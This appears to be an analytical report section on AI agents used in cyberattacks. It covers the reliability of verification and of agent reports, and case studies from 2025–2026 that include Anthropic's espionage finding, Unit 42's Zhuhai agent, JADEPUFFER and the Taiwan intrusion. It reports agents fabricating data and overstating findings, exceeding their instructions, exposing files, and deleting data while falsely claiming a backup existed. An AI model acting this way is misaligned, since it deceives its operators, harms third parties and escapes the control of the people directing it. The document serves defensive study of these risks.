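Melo and colleagues propose building safety in from the start. In their simplest design, a second program, the judge, checks each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. If the model always stops, this guarantees outputs that the judge accepts, and nobody has to predict the model. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The guarantee can also fail when the model runs in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge has approved only single outputs. They suggest forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps.

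Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a system may rewrite itself. He accepts that someone could verify one fixed, finite system, but proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether its safety will survive the next rewrite. This too is a theorem about all systems. A developer could refuse every rewrite that lacks a proof of safety, but this would mean rejecting many useful ones.

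Even when a check is possible in principle, it may take too long. An input of 300 bits, about 38 characters of plain text, has some 10⁹⁰ possible values, far too many to try. Other methods avoid trying every value, but no known method is fast in every case. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Großmann notes that such results describe the worst case, so a particular restricted system may still be easy to verify.

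Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to extend the impossibility to particular systems. If a simple procedure could predict whether an intelligent agent would act safely, the agent could use it too. It would then know the outcome of its own deliberation before deliberating, which they believe no intelligent system can do with certainty. They admit this premise rests on intuition. It also seems too strong, since people often know beforehand what they won't decide, as when someone choosing what to cook for guests is quite sure they won't serve poison.

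### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. *A probabilistic tour of visual attention and gaze shift computational models* (2016) defines it as the divergence of the later beliefs from the earlier ones. For a list of possibilities M and new data D, that is

surprise = Σ P(M|D) · log₂( P(M|D) / P(M) )

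where P(M) is the belief in a possibility before the data, P(M|D) is the belief afterwards, and the sum runs over all the possibilities.

Suppose two defenders see the same test result, and both end up 95% sure that a model has a certain skill. The first began at 1% and the second at 40%. Their surprises are

- first defender: 0.95 · log₂(0.95/0.01) + 0.05 · log₂(0.05/0.99) ≈ 6.0 bits
- second defender: 0.95 · log₂(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 · log₂(0.05/0.60) ≈ 1.0 bit

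The two defenders must have interpreted the test differently. To go from 1% to 95%, the first must think a model with the skill is about 1,900 times as likely to produce the result as a model without it. The second needs a factor of only 28.5, and may have allowed for a lucky pass or leaked answers. With that factor, the first defender would have gone from 1% to about 22%, a surprise of only 0.7 bits.

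The number of bits depends on the direction of the comparison. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) measures the divergence of the earlier beliefs from the later ones, which would give 4.2 and 1.7 bits.

Bayesian surprise is also different from improbability. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Itti and Baldi's example of a television screen full of static. Nobody could predict the exact pattern of dots, but once viewers know they are watching static, the next pattern hardly changes their beliefs. Likewise, if an agent names its folders differently on every run, the manager may be unable to predict the names but learn nothing new from seeing them.

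This casts doubt on Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. Even if the two defenders were equally intelligent and looking at the same model, one would be six times as surprised as the other.

### The end, the means and the side effects

According to *Vingean uncertainty*, as an agent becomes more capable than the person watching it, that person becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. An attacker with a very capable agent might therefore have good reason to expect the result without knowing which systems the agent will touch, what traces it will leave or who else it will hurt. Yampolskiy notes that infinitely many paths lead to any desired state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects.

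A defender who knows what an attacker wants can make some preparations without knowing how the attacker will try to get it. Someone meeting a friend at the airport can wait there without knowing the friend's route, and a company can put its strongest protection around its customer records without listing every way to reach them. But knowing the friend's destination doesn't help the owner of a parked car, which the friend could scrape along the way even on an innocent trip.

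## When an attacker's AI fails or misreports

A plan that depends on an AI agent needs a known success rate, truthful reports, and results the operator can check. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't know the route to the airport can rely on a friend who has driven there before and would admit to being lost, and can see whether the car has arrived.

With some effort, the furniture maker's office manager can run the agent on practice folders, open the drive in the morning to see if its report is true, and ask a colleague about any contract that looks odd. An attacker usually has a harder time. The target system belongs to somebody else, so the attacker can't rehearse on it freely, and a success rate from practice on other systems may not carry over. Some reports are easy to check, such as whether a stolen password works. But judging whether a stolen design is valuable takes someone who knows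 the field, and an attacker may have no way to confirm that the victim hasn't noticed the attack.

An experienced attacker can often tell from a single implausible detail that an AI's report is wrong. Attackers who use AI because they lack skill have the most to gain from its help, but they are also the least able to tell when that help is bad, because checking it takes the skill they lack.

### What false reports do to a plan

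If 10% of an agent's reports are false, independently of one another, and a plan depends on six of them, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that must get 32 steps right, but an operator who sees a step fail can try again.

Checking improves the odds, but how much depends on who does it. The table assumes that the checker never rejects a true report and replaces each rejected report with another that passes the same check.

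| Share of false reports the checker catches | False share of the accepted reports | Chance that all six are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 60% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 72% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 88% |

Errors may also share a cause. For example, an agent that has mistaken a test system for the real one could get all six reports wrong. The plan would hold 90% of the time if false reports always came six at a time, but only 40% of the time if no plan ever contained more than one.

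Checking also uses up much of the time an agent saves. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours and an agent 5, which is twenty times as fast. If a person then needs 10 hours to check the result, the job takes 15 hours, which is only about seven times as fast. If checking takes 50 hours, the job goes less than twice as fast, however quick the agent is.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it closed the accounts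 involved and warned the organisations affected.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to go further. In its summary, Anthropic says they were involved at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. The full report gives two examples. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the person for 5 to 20 minutes.

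Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Nobody can properly check four hours of an agent's work in ten minutes. A person can read a summary in that time, but Claude wrote the summaries too. Either the attackers did a lot of checking that the ten minutes don't include, or they approved some stages largely on trust. Murray, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that false reports may help to explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. That is plausible, but strong defences at the targets or Anthropic's intervention could also explain the low success rate. Anthropic has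 not said what share of the reports were false, so there is no measured figure to compare with the 10% in the example above.

### Doubts about the 80 to 90%

Outside researchers accepted much of Anthropic's account but questioned the autonomy figure. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes three of them. Katerina Mitrokotsa, of the University of St. Gallen, saw a "hybrid model" in which the AI coordinated work under human direction. She found 90% hard to believe, partly because people had to correct errors such as the invented login details. Seun Ajao, of Manchester Metropolitan University, also thought the account was probably overstated, but he found it more believable because of the errors and the low number of successful intrusions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks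 trivial but thought it was new for an AI to have largely coordinated them.

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when they don't do so for anyone else. Murray had a similar doubt, and also noted that Anthropic had published little evidence others could examine.

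In his question, Tentler treats a share of the work as a success rate. An agent can do 90% of the work and get much of it wrong. The attackers achieved a handful of intrusions in about 30 attempts, which doesn't require Claude to have worked unusually well for them.

The figure has other weaknesses. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so its records would not show an afternoon that someone spent testing passwords with other software. The estimate also depends on what is counted. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, so it would account for most of the actions even if people had made every important decision. The human share of the effort may well have been larger than 10 to 20%, and checking is the part Anthropic was least able to see.

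### How reliable attacks had become by late 2026

An attack can fail even when AI helps produce a working exploit. In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker (SiliconANGLE, *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit*, 2026). The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but their implementation errors probably hindered them. Google told the maker, which repaired the flaw.

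By November, at least some attackers no longer needed a person to approve each stage. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that Google believes AI ran an intrusion from beginning to end. Data from the victims suggested that they were French websites in media, entertainment and education. A year earlier, Anthropic had described false reports as an obstacle to this kind of attack. The obstacle evidently did not prevent this one, though the targets may have been easier than the technology companies and government agencies attacked in 2025. The attackers also gave up stealth for speed, and their tools left conspicuous traces.

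When software makers fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of purported exploits for them appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Anyone who wanted to use one, or to defend against it, first had to find out whether it worked.

AI agents look more dependable in Switzerland's first confirmed cases, but there are only five. Four of the attacks succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Even if the five cases were a random sample, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 28% to over 99%. The sample is probably not random, since a successful attack gives investigators more to find.

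The same problem affects larger collections. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports of attacks in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. AI carried out attack work itself, rather than assisting a person, in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of 80 from 2025 (16%), and 79 of 177 from 2026 up to 17 November (45%). Across all years, the database classifies 25 attacks as run by AI on its own and 67 as semi-autonomous. Only 57 of the 289 have two or more independent publishers as sources.

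This is reasonable evidence that attackers now leave more of the work to AI, but it is a poor guide to how often the AI succeeds, because failures that nobody notices go unreported. Controlled tests do count failures, and Mythos Preview did clearly better than Opus 4.6 on AISI's 32-step network. But nobody was defending that network, and AISI's testers could tell for certain whether an agent had finished. An attacker in late 2026 had a much better tool than the group Anthropic caught in 2025, but still had no reliable estimate of how often it would succeed against a particular target.

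### How often models guess

Some false reports come from a model's tendency to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. A revision in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy.

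The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and shows how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of holding back.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort have the lowest rate, 4%. The firm's autumn figures at maximum effort were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The effort setting can matter too, since Artificial Analysis reported in late October that Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, compared with 4% at medium.

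A model can have a high guessing rate without being wrong often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Out of the 21% it didn't get right, that is a guessing rate of roughly 57%.

Users mostly want to know how many of the answers they receive are false. If a is the accuracy and h the guessing rate, and partial answers are rare enough to ignore, that share is

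h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a))

About 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gives are false. For a hypothetical model with an accuracy of only 50% and a guessing rate of 4%, the share would be just under 4%. That model would leave 48 out of 100 questions unanswered, but its user would know which ones to look up elsewhere. Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly, but its user has to find out which of its answers are wrong.

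These questions test factual knowledge, and an agent that guesses at an obscure date may still report truthfully on whether a file copied correctly, so the rates don't measure how many of an agent's reports would be false in an attack. But they show that experience with one model, or even one setting, is a poor guide to how far to trust another.

### Can novices tell when the AI is wrong?

Trials that give AI to beginners test the model and user together. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial divided 157 people into a group with AI and a group without, and participants attempted three simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks, and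 most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills.

Novices gained most on the opening questions. The researchers think AI did more to give them some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue than to improve their work throughout. Refusals also made the AI unreliable. Half of the people with AI had a model decline a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both far behind the best models of late 2026.

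Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial in a real biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to both the internet and leading AI models without their safety filters, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the procedures.

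Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed a core set of three tasks, which was the study's main measure. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (P = 0.759). The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

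The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without (P = 0.025), though leaving out the others makes the comparison less reliable. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose to pool all the tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Completion was also higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

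Test scores had suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write such questions, whereas novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer. Confidence in the models fell among people using them, while the belief that AI would have helped grew among those without access.

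A reanalysis from November 2026 shows how wrong advice can be mistaken for clumsiness. According to the original records, 60 people with AI requested materials for one of the core tasks, and 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the others appeared to have failed at the hands-on work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the laboratory notebooks and found that 31 of the 60 had made a wrong choice before the hands-on part of their last attempt. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of 29 is 41%, about twice the success rate the original records implied.

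The models often gave participants wrong advice, including on choices that required no manual skill. A novice who followed it could do everything else well and still fail. Some of the 31 might have failed even with good advice, so the 41% is an upper estimate of the success rate the whole group would have had with it.

Novices can also fail to use an AI's good answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

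Other laboratory evidence is less reassuring for defenders. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one sensitive procedure. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI's help. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain part of the difference from the 2025 trial. Luca Righetti, who helped run that trial, cautions in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such experiments overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

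Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the 2025 trial, and that they cope much better with badly worded requests. Experts can compensate for bad answers, so better answers may help novices most. The 2025 trial is now less reassuring for defenders, because its results depended partly on those mistakes.

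## When an attacker's AI goes beyond its instructions

An AI agent that does more than its operator asked can ruin an attack even if each extra action succeeds. Suppose someone pays a burglar to photograph a contract in an office. The burglar also breaks into the police union next door, sets off the sprinklers, which destroy the contract, and leaves the client's phone number on a desk. The client now has a victim they didn't choose, damage they didn't want and a good chance of being identified. Each of these makes retaliation more likely.

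Attackers' agents run on the same kinds of model as the agents in the July incidents, so training can lead them to go too far in the same ways. At least one attacker tried to set limits. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agent that spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre. The operator gave the agent a range of addresses to attack, put three machines off limits, and otherwise sent messages as short as "Go on" and "Stop". Mascellino does not report whether the agent left the three machines alone.

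### An agent that changed its targets

In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of an attacker based in Zhuhai, in southern China. The attacker used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent, and sent it commands through the messaging app Telegram.

In a session on 7 May, the agent began with a widely used program and found 84 systems running it, but its attack failed because of how the target was set up. The agent then ruled out the whole program, compared how widely people used ten families of software, and chose another, which ran on 647,017 systems worldwide. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 in China, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. Its attacks on these failed too, because the systems required a login.

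The agent's switch from the first program went beyond its instructions if the attacker had asked it to attack that program, but not if the attacker had asked it to find something to break into. Unit 42 does not give the wording of the instructions, and reports only that it recovered no operator input after the initial task. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) goes further and states that the operator sent one instruction "and walked away". The lack of recovered input doesn't prove that the operator left, since an operator can watch without typing.

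The choice of country is also puzzling. Only about 4% of the systems running the second program were in China, but the agent concentrated on those. An attacker who lives in China has good reason to avoid trouble with the Chinese police. When the attacker worked by hand, their most persistent effort was against a government body in Malaysia. The attacker may have asked for Chinese targets, or the agent may have drifted towards them.

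The agent's own attacks did not fully compromise any target. The attacker, working manually, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The two methods together covered more than 460 targets. Each additional target increases the chance of getting caught. Suppose each target has an independent 1% chance of starting an investigation that leads back to the attacker. The chance of at least one such investigation is then 33% for 40 targets and 99% for 460. An agent that widens its search can therefore expose its operator to much more risk than the operator agreed to.

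### Who left the files open?

Unit 42 could study this attacker so closely because the agent exposed the attacker's files. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server that opened the attacker's entire home directory to the internet, including tool settings, access keys, target lists and session logs. Unit 42 judges that the attacker did not intend this, partly because the same person had taken care to remove evidence elsewhere.

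In this case the agent itself caused the exposure while carrying out an order. It is as if the furniture maker's office manager asked her agent to share a folder with a client and it shared the whole drive. The exposure gave Unit 42 the evidence for a public report on the attacker's tools and targets, and Unit 42 also shared its findings with other security companies. OpenAI had separately closed an account that it believes belonged to the campaign before Unit 42 shared those findings.

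The evidence is weaker in a second case from the same month. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, report finding three open directories on a Hong Kong server between 9 and 13 July. The directories held 585 files, including stolen login details, malware and logs from the same harness, Hermes. The operator had turned off the prompts that ask a person to approve risky commands. The logs show the agent exploring the ministry's machines and listing documents, including personnel records dating to 2012.

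Nobody has established whether the agent or the operator opened those directories. Hunt.io writes that the operator "left their panel exposed", but the panel is the web page for controlling the agent. The published logs do not show the agent making any files public. One directory held 62 malicious programs ready to send to other machines, so somebody may have made that one public on purpose. If the exposure was careless, the operator is at least as likely as the agent to have caused it.

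The logs also contain no sign that the agent exceeded its orders. The operator didn't approve each step, but Hunt.io found indications that the operator had told the agent to search the folder containing the personnel records. How the attackers first got in is unknown, and Hunt.io found no evidence that files left the network. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry has not publicly acknowledged the intrusion.

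Users of this harness often leave files exposed. Hunt.io searched for open directories containing the agent's result files and got 575 matches. One server can produce several matches, and many people use Hermes for legitimate work, so this is not a count of attackers.

These cases can't show how often attackers' agents give them away. The security group Malbear Labs discovered the telecommunications attack during a routine sweep for exposed directories, which would have missed any attacker whose agent hadn't left files exposed.

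### Damage that defeats a ransom demand

Extortion depends on limiting the damage, because victims pay to get something back. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) of the security company Sysdig describes an attack in which an AI agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a company's server, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. The agent kept no copy of the key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. It then deleted whole databases. It wrote in a code comment that the data had already been backed up, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

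A victim who thinks only about recovering the data should pay at most

p × V

where V is what the data are worth and p is the chance that paying will bring them back. If the data are worth $500,000 and the victim puts p at 80%, the most it makes sense to pay is $400,000. At 10%, it is $50,000. The first victim of such an agent may not know that the key is gone and may pay anyway. Later victims who have heard about it have no reason to.

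Trend Micro, another security company, concludes that this operation could not have earned anything, partly because the payment address was a placeholder. Clark is less sure. The address appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, but it also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. A deceived victim could have sent money to that wallet, although its owner may not be the attacker.

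Clark could not see the operator's instructions. In Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), the analyst Aaron Walton argues that a person, apparently an unskilled one, was still directing the model. That person may never have thought about the key, or may have wanted to destroy the data all along. The damage would ruin a plan to sell the data back, but nobody has shown that the operator had such a plan or that the agent departed from it.

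An older case shows that attackers can provoke retaliation through damage they did not intend. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without any known help from an AI agent. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel. DarkSide said it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. It then announced that it was closing, and a month after the attack the US Department of Justice had recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial had paid.

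### Two programs that spread too far

Malicious software was escaping its makers' control long before it could make choices. Two of the best-known worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, did far more damage than their apparent purpose required.

| | Morris worm (1988) | NotPetya (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | Spread widely without attracting attention | Disrupt Ukraine |
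| Actual effect | Slowed or crashed about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | Disabled companies in Europe, Asia and the Americas |
| Estimated cost | $100,000 to $10 million | About $10 billion |

Robert Morris, a graduate student, wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he tried to keep the worm from piling up on the same machine. When it reached a computer that reported already having a copy, it was meant to install another only one time in seven. Morris underestimated how often the worm would reach such computers. After 70 of these contacts, a machine would have about 10 extra copies, each trying to spread. When he realised what was happening, a friend helped him send out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. He received probation,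 community service and a fine of $10,050. The cost range comes from a 1989 report by the US General Accounting Office and is wide because little had been measured.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims could not recover their data by paying. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The software first spread among users of a Ukrainian accounting program, then reached the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The United States cited the attack when it imposed sanctions in 2018, and in 2020 it charged six Russian officers over this and other operations.

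People disagree about how much of NotPetya's spread was an accident. Some security researchers think its makers wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. The damage to Rosneft, a Russian oil company, is hard to explain as part of that plan, but the makers may have expected some losses in Russia and accepted them. As in Clark's case, we can't tell from the damage alone what the attackers wanted.

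### How agents differ from worms

A worm applies the same rules on every machine. Morris knew his program's rules but was wrong about the network, and a specialist with the code and a good model of the network could have foreseen the result. An agent's operator may be wrong about the agent as well as the network. The Zhuhai attacker could not have learned from the code of Hermes which program the agent would turn to when its first attack failed, and the agent might have chosen differently on a second run.

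Worms are dangerous on a larger scale. NotPetya's makers could not stop it once it was spreading by itself. The agent in the Unit 42 case probed a few dozen systems and depended on a model running on another company's computers. That company could have cut it off, and the attacker could have told it to stop. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines doesn't depend on such a company, but can still tell the agent to stop.

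An agent can also follow a limit that nobody has programmed. The operator in the telecommunications case could put three machines off limits in a short message. An agent may even stop without being told to, as one of Anthropic's research models did when it identified a system as real. But an agent may misread a limit or reason its way around it, while a correctly programmed limit in a worm works the same way every time. The history of worms is therefore good evidence that attackers misjudge how far an attack will spread and that victims retaliate for effects nobody wanted, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent will choose the wrong target.

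### When the attacker is a state

A criminal whose agent hits the wrong company may move on, but a military commander has legal duties before an attack as well as political problems after it. In armed conflict, the commander must not use methods whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, and must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander cannot make that judgement properly if the agent might add a hospital's network to its targets during the attack.

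In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage it can do before a person regains control, as well as on how often it fails. Suppose a faulty system picks ten wrong targets a minute. If a person must approve each one, they may stop the system after its first mistake. If nobody is watching and the fault goes unnoticed for half an hour, there could be 300 mistakes. Identical systems can also share a fault and fail together. One of Scharre's examples is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although people were supervising it. He warns that such failures could escalate a conflict that neither side meant to widen.

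*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates three things that people call predictability: whether a system performs as consistently as it did in tests, whether anyone can foresee its individual actions, and whether anyone can foresee the effects of those actions. People can sometimes foresee the effects without foreseeing the actions, as with the drive to the airport. But when an agent picks its own targets, the effects depend on which actions it chooses.

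UNIDIR's follow-up, *Known Unknowns* (2021), adds that commanders can know that autonomous systems will cause accidents without knowing when or in what form. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or ask for further instructions. But the policy exempts cyber operations, so it does not apply to the kind of agent in the 2026 cases.

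An intrusion in Taiwan shows how such an agent could cause a crisis. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes agents that spent four days in July inside Taiwanese government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents then turned to a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. SecureWorld writes that they scanned these organisations for weaknesses, but Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that they moved into their systems, which would be much more serious.

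According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), the agents decided for themselves when to expand into new sectors. Tenable also quotes a security executive, Kevin Surace, who says people selected the targets and set the objectives. Both accounts can be true if people chose the government as a target and the agents chose what to attack next. Nobody has shown that a state was responsible. Tenable thinks a contractor close to a state, or a patriotic hacker, is slightly more likely than a state-sponsored operation, but the technical evidence comes from a single company, Dream.

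Suppose a state had been responsible and had wanted only personnel records. The victim would see an intruder at its nuclear safety agency and would have to guess why. Say it starts with a 10% belief that the intruder is preparing sabotage, and thinks a saboteur would probe that agency 80% of the time. How worried it should be then depends on how often it thinks a mere spy's agent would wander there:

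- if 2% of the time, the probability of sabotage rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.018), or about 82%
- if 20% of the time, it rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%

A government that knows agents often overreach therefore has less reason to treat an intrusion as a threat of sabotage. But real saboteurs can exploit that knowledge by blaming the agent. OpenAI could tell Hugging Face and the public that its agents had acted without permission, and outside investigators could read the transcripts. A state running a secret operation would have to admit to it and reveal the instructions it gave the agent before anyone could check the same explanation.

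So far, states have reacted to cyberattacks with some restraint. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage in several countries, and the known American response was public blame, sanctions and criminal charges. None of the 2026 cases is known to have led to military retaliation. This record is somewhat reassuring about the effects of a single overreaching agent in peacetime, but less so about a crisis in which both sides expect an attack and have only minutes to decide what an intrusion means.

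## How well defenders have foreseen AI threats

Defences take time to build, so defenders have to guess what attackers will be able to do by the time the defences are ready. Since 2024, researchers and government agencies have published enough of these guesses to compare with what happened, and the record is mixed.

### What goes into a threat model

The furniture maker's office manager could write a simple threat model in an afternoon. The most likely attacker is a criminal group that wants a ransom. It would probably get in with a stolen password, and the firm could lose fifteen years of designs and contracts. She can learn all of that from past attacks on similar firms.

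Past attacks are a better guide to what attackers want than to how many criminals will be able to carry out attacks next year, how fast and how cheaply. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that AI will probably not change what attackers want, but will increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A threat model's account of attackers' means therefore depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

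The longer a defence takes to put in place, the further ahead that forecast has to reach. Suppose a new backup system takes 18 months to buy and install. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for security tasks from eight months to 4.7. Over 18 months, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow nearly fivefold at the first rate and about 14-fold at the second. Two managers who planned three months apart, each using the best estimate available, would therefore have prepared for attackers with very different capabilities.

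Many organisations never forecast AI misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse an AI system. If a misuse is not on the list, nobody tests for it or estimates its probability, however good the later analysis is.

### Can it, how well, and does anyone?

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out three stages for judging whether people will use an AI system for a particular harmful purpose: plausibility, performance and observed use.

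| Stage | Question | Sources of evidence | A way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do it at all? | Experts who try to make it do so | A better prompt or tool might work where theirs failed |
| Performance | How well does it do it? | Benchmarks, experiments with people, comparison with other methods | Results may not carry over to real conditions |
| Observed use | Do people use it this way? | Monitoring by AI companies, investigations, incident databases | Attackers hide what they do |

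One success is enough to establish that a harmful use is plausible, and Goldstein and Sastry would accept weaker evidence. If a model can design new harmless chemicals, for example, it may plausibly be able to design harmful ones. They also suggest a safety margin, under which testers should treat a harmful use as plausible if the model fails at the task now but could succeed with further training or better tools.

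It is much harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can, and the result depends partly on who does the testing. An AI company's staff know the most about eliciting a model's abilities, but they may know little about a particular threat, and they may play down risks if they think their employer wants to release the model. Outside experts have broader knowledge, but they often have to sign agreements that could discourage them from speaking publicly.

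Goldstein and Sastry's assessment can start only after someone has identified a harmful use. To find such uses, they suggest asking experts, studying past incidents, reading published lists of risks, following up on policymakers' concerns, and looking for weak points in high-risk systems. They acknowledge that the assessment is limited by what people think of.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April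 2025.

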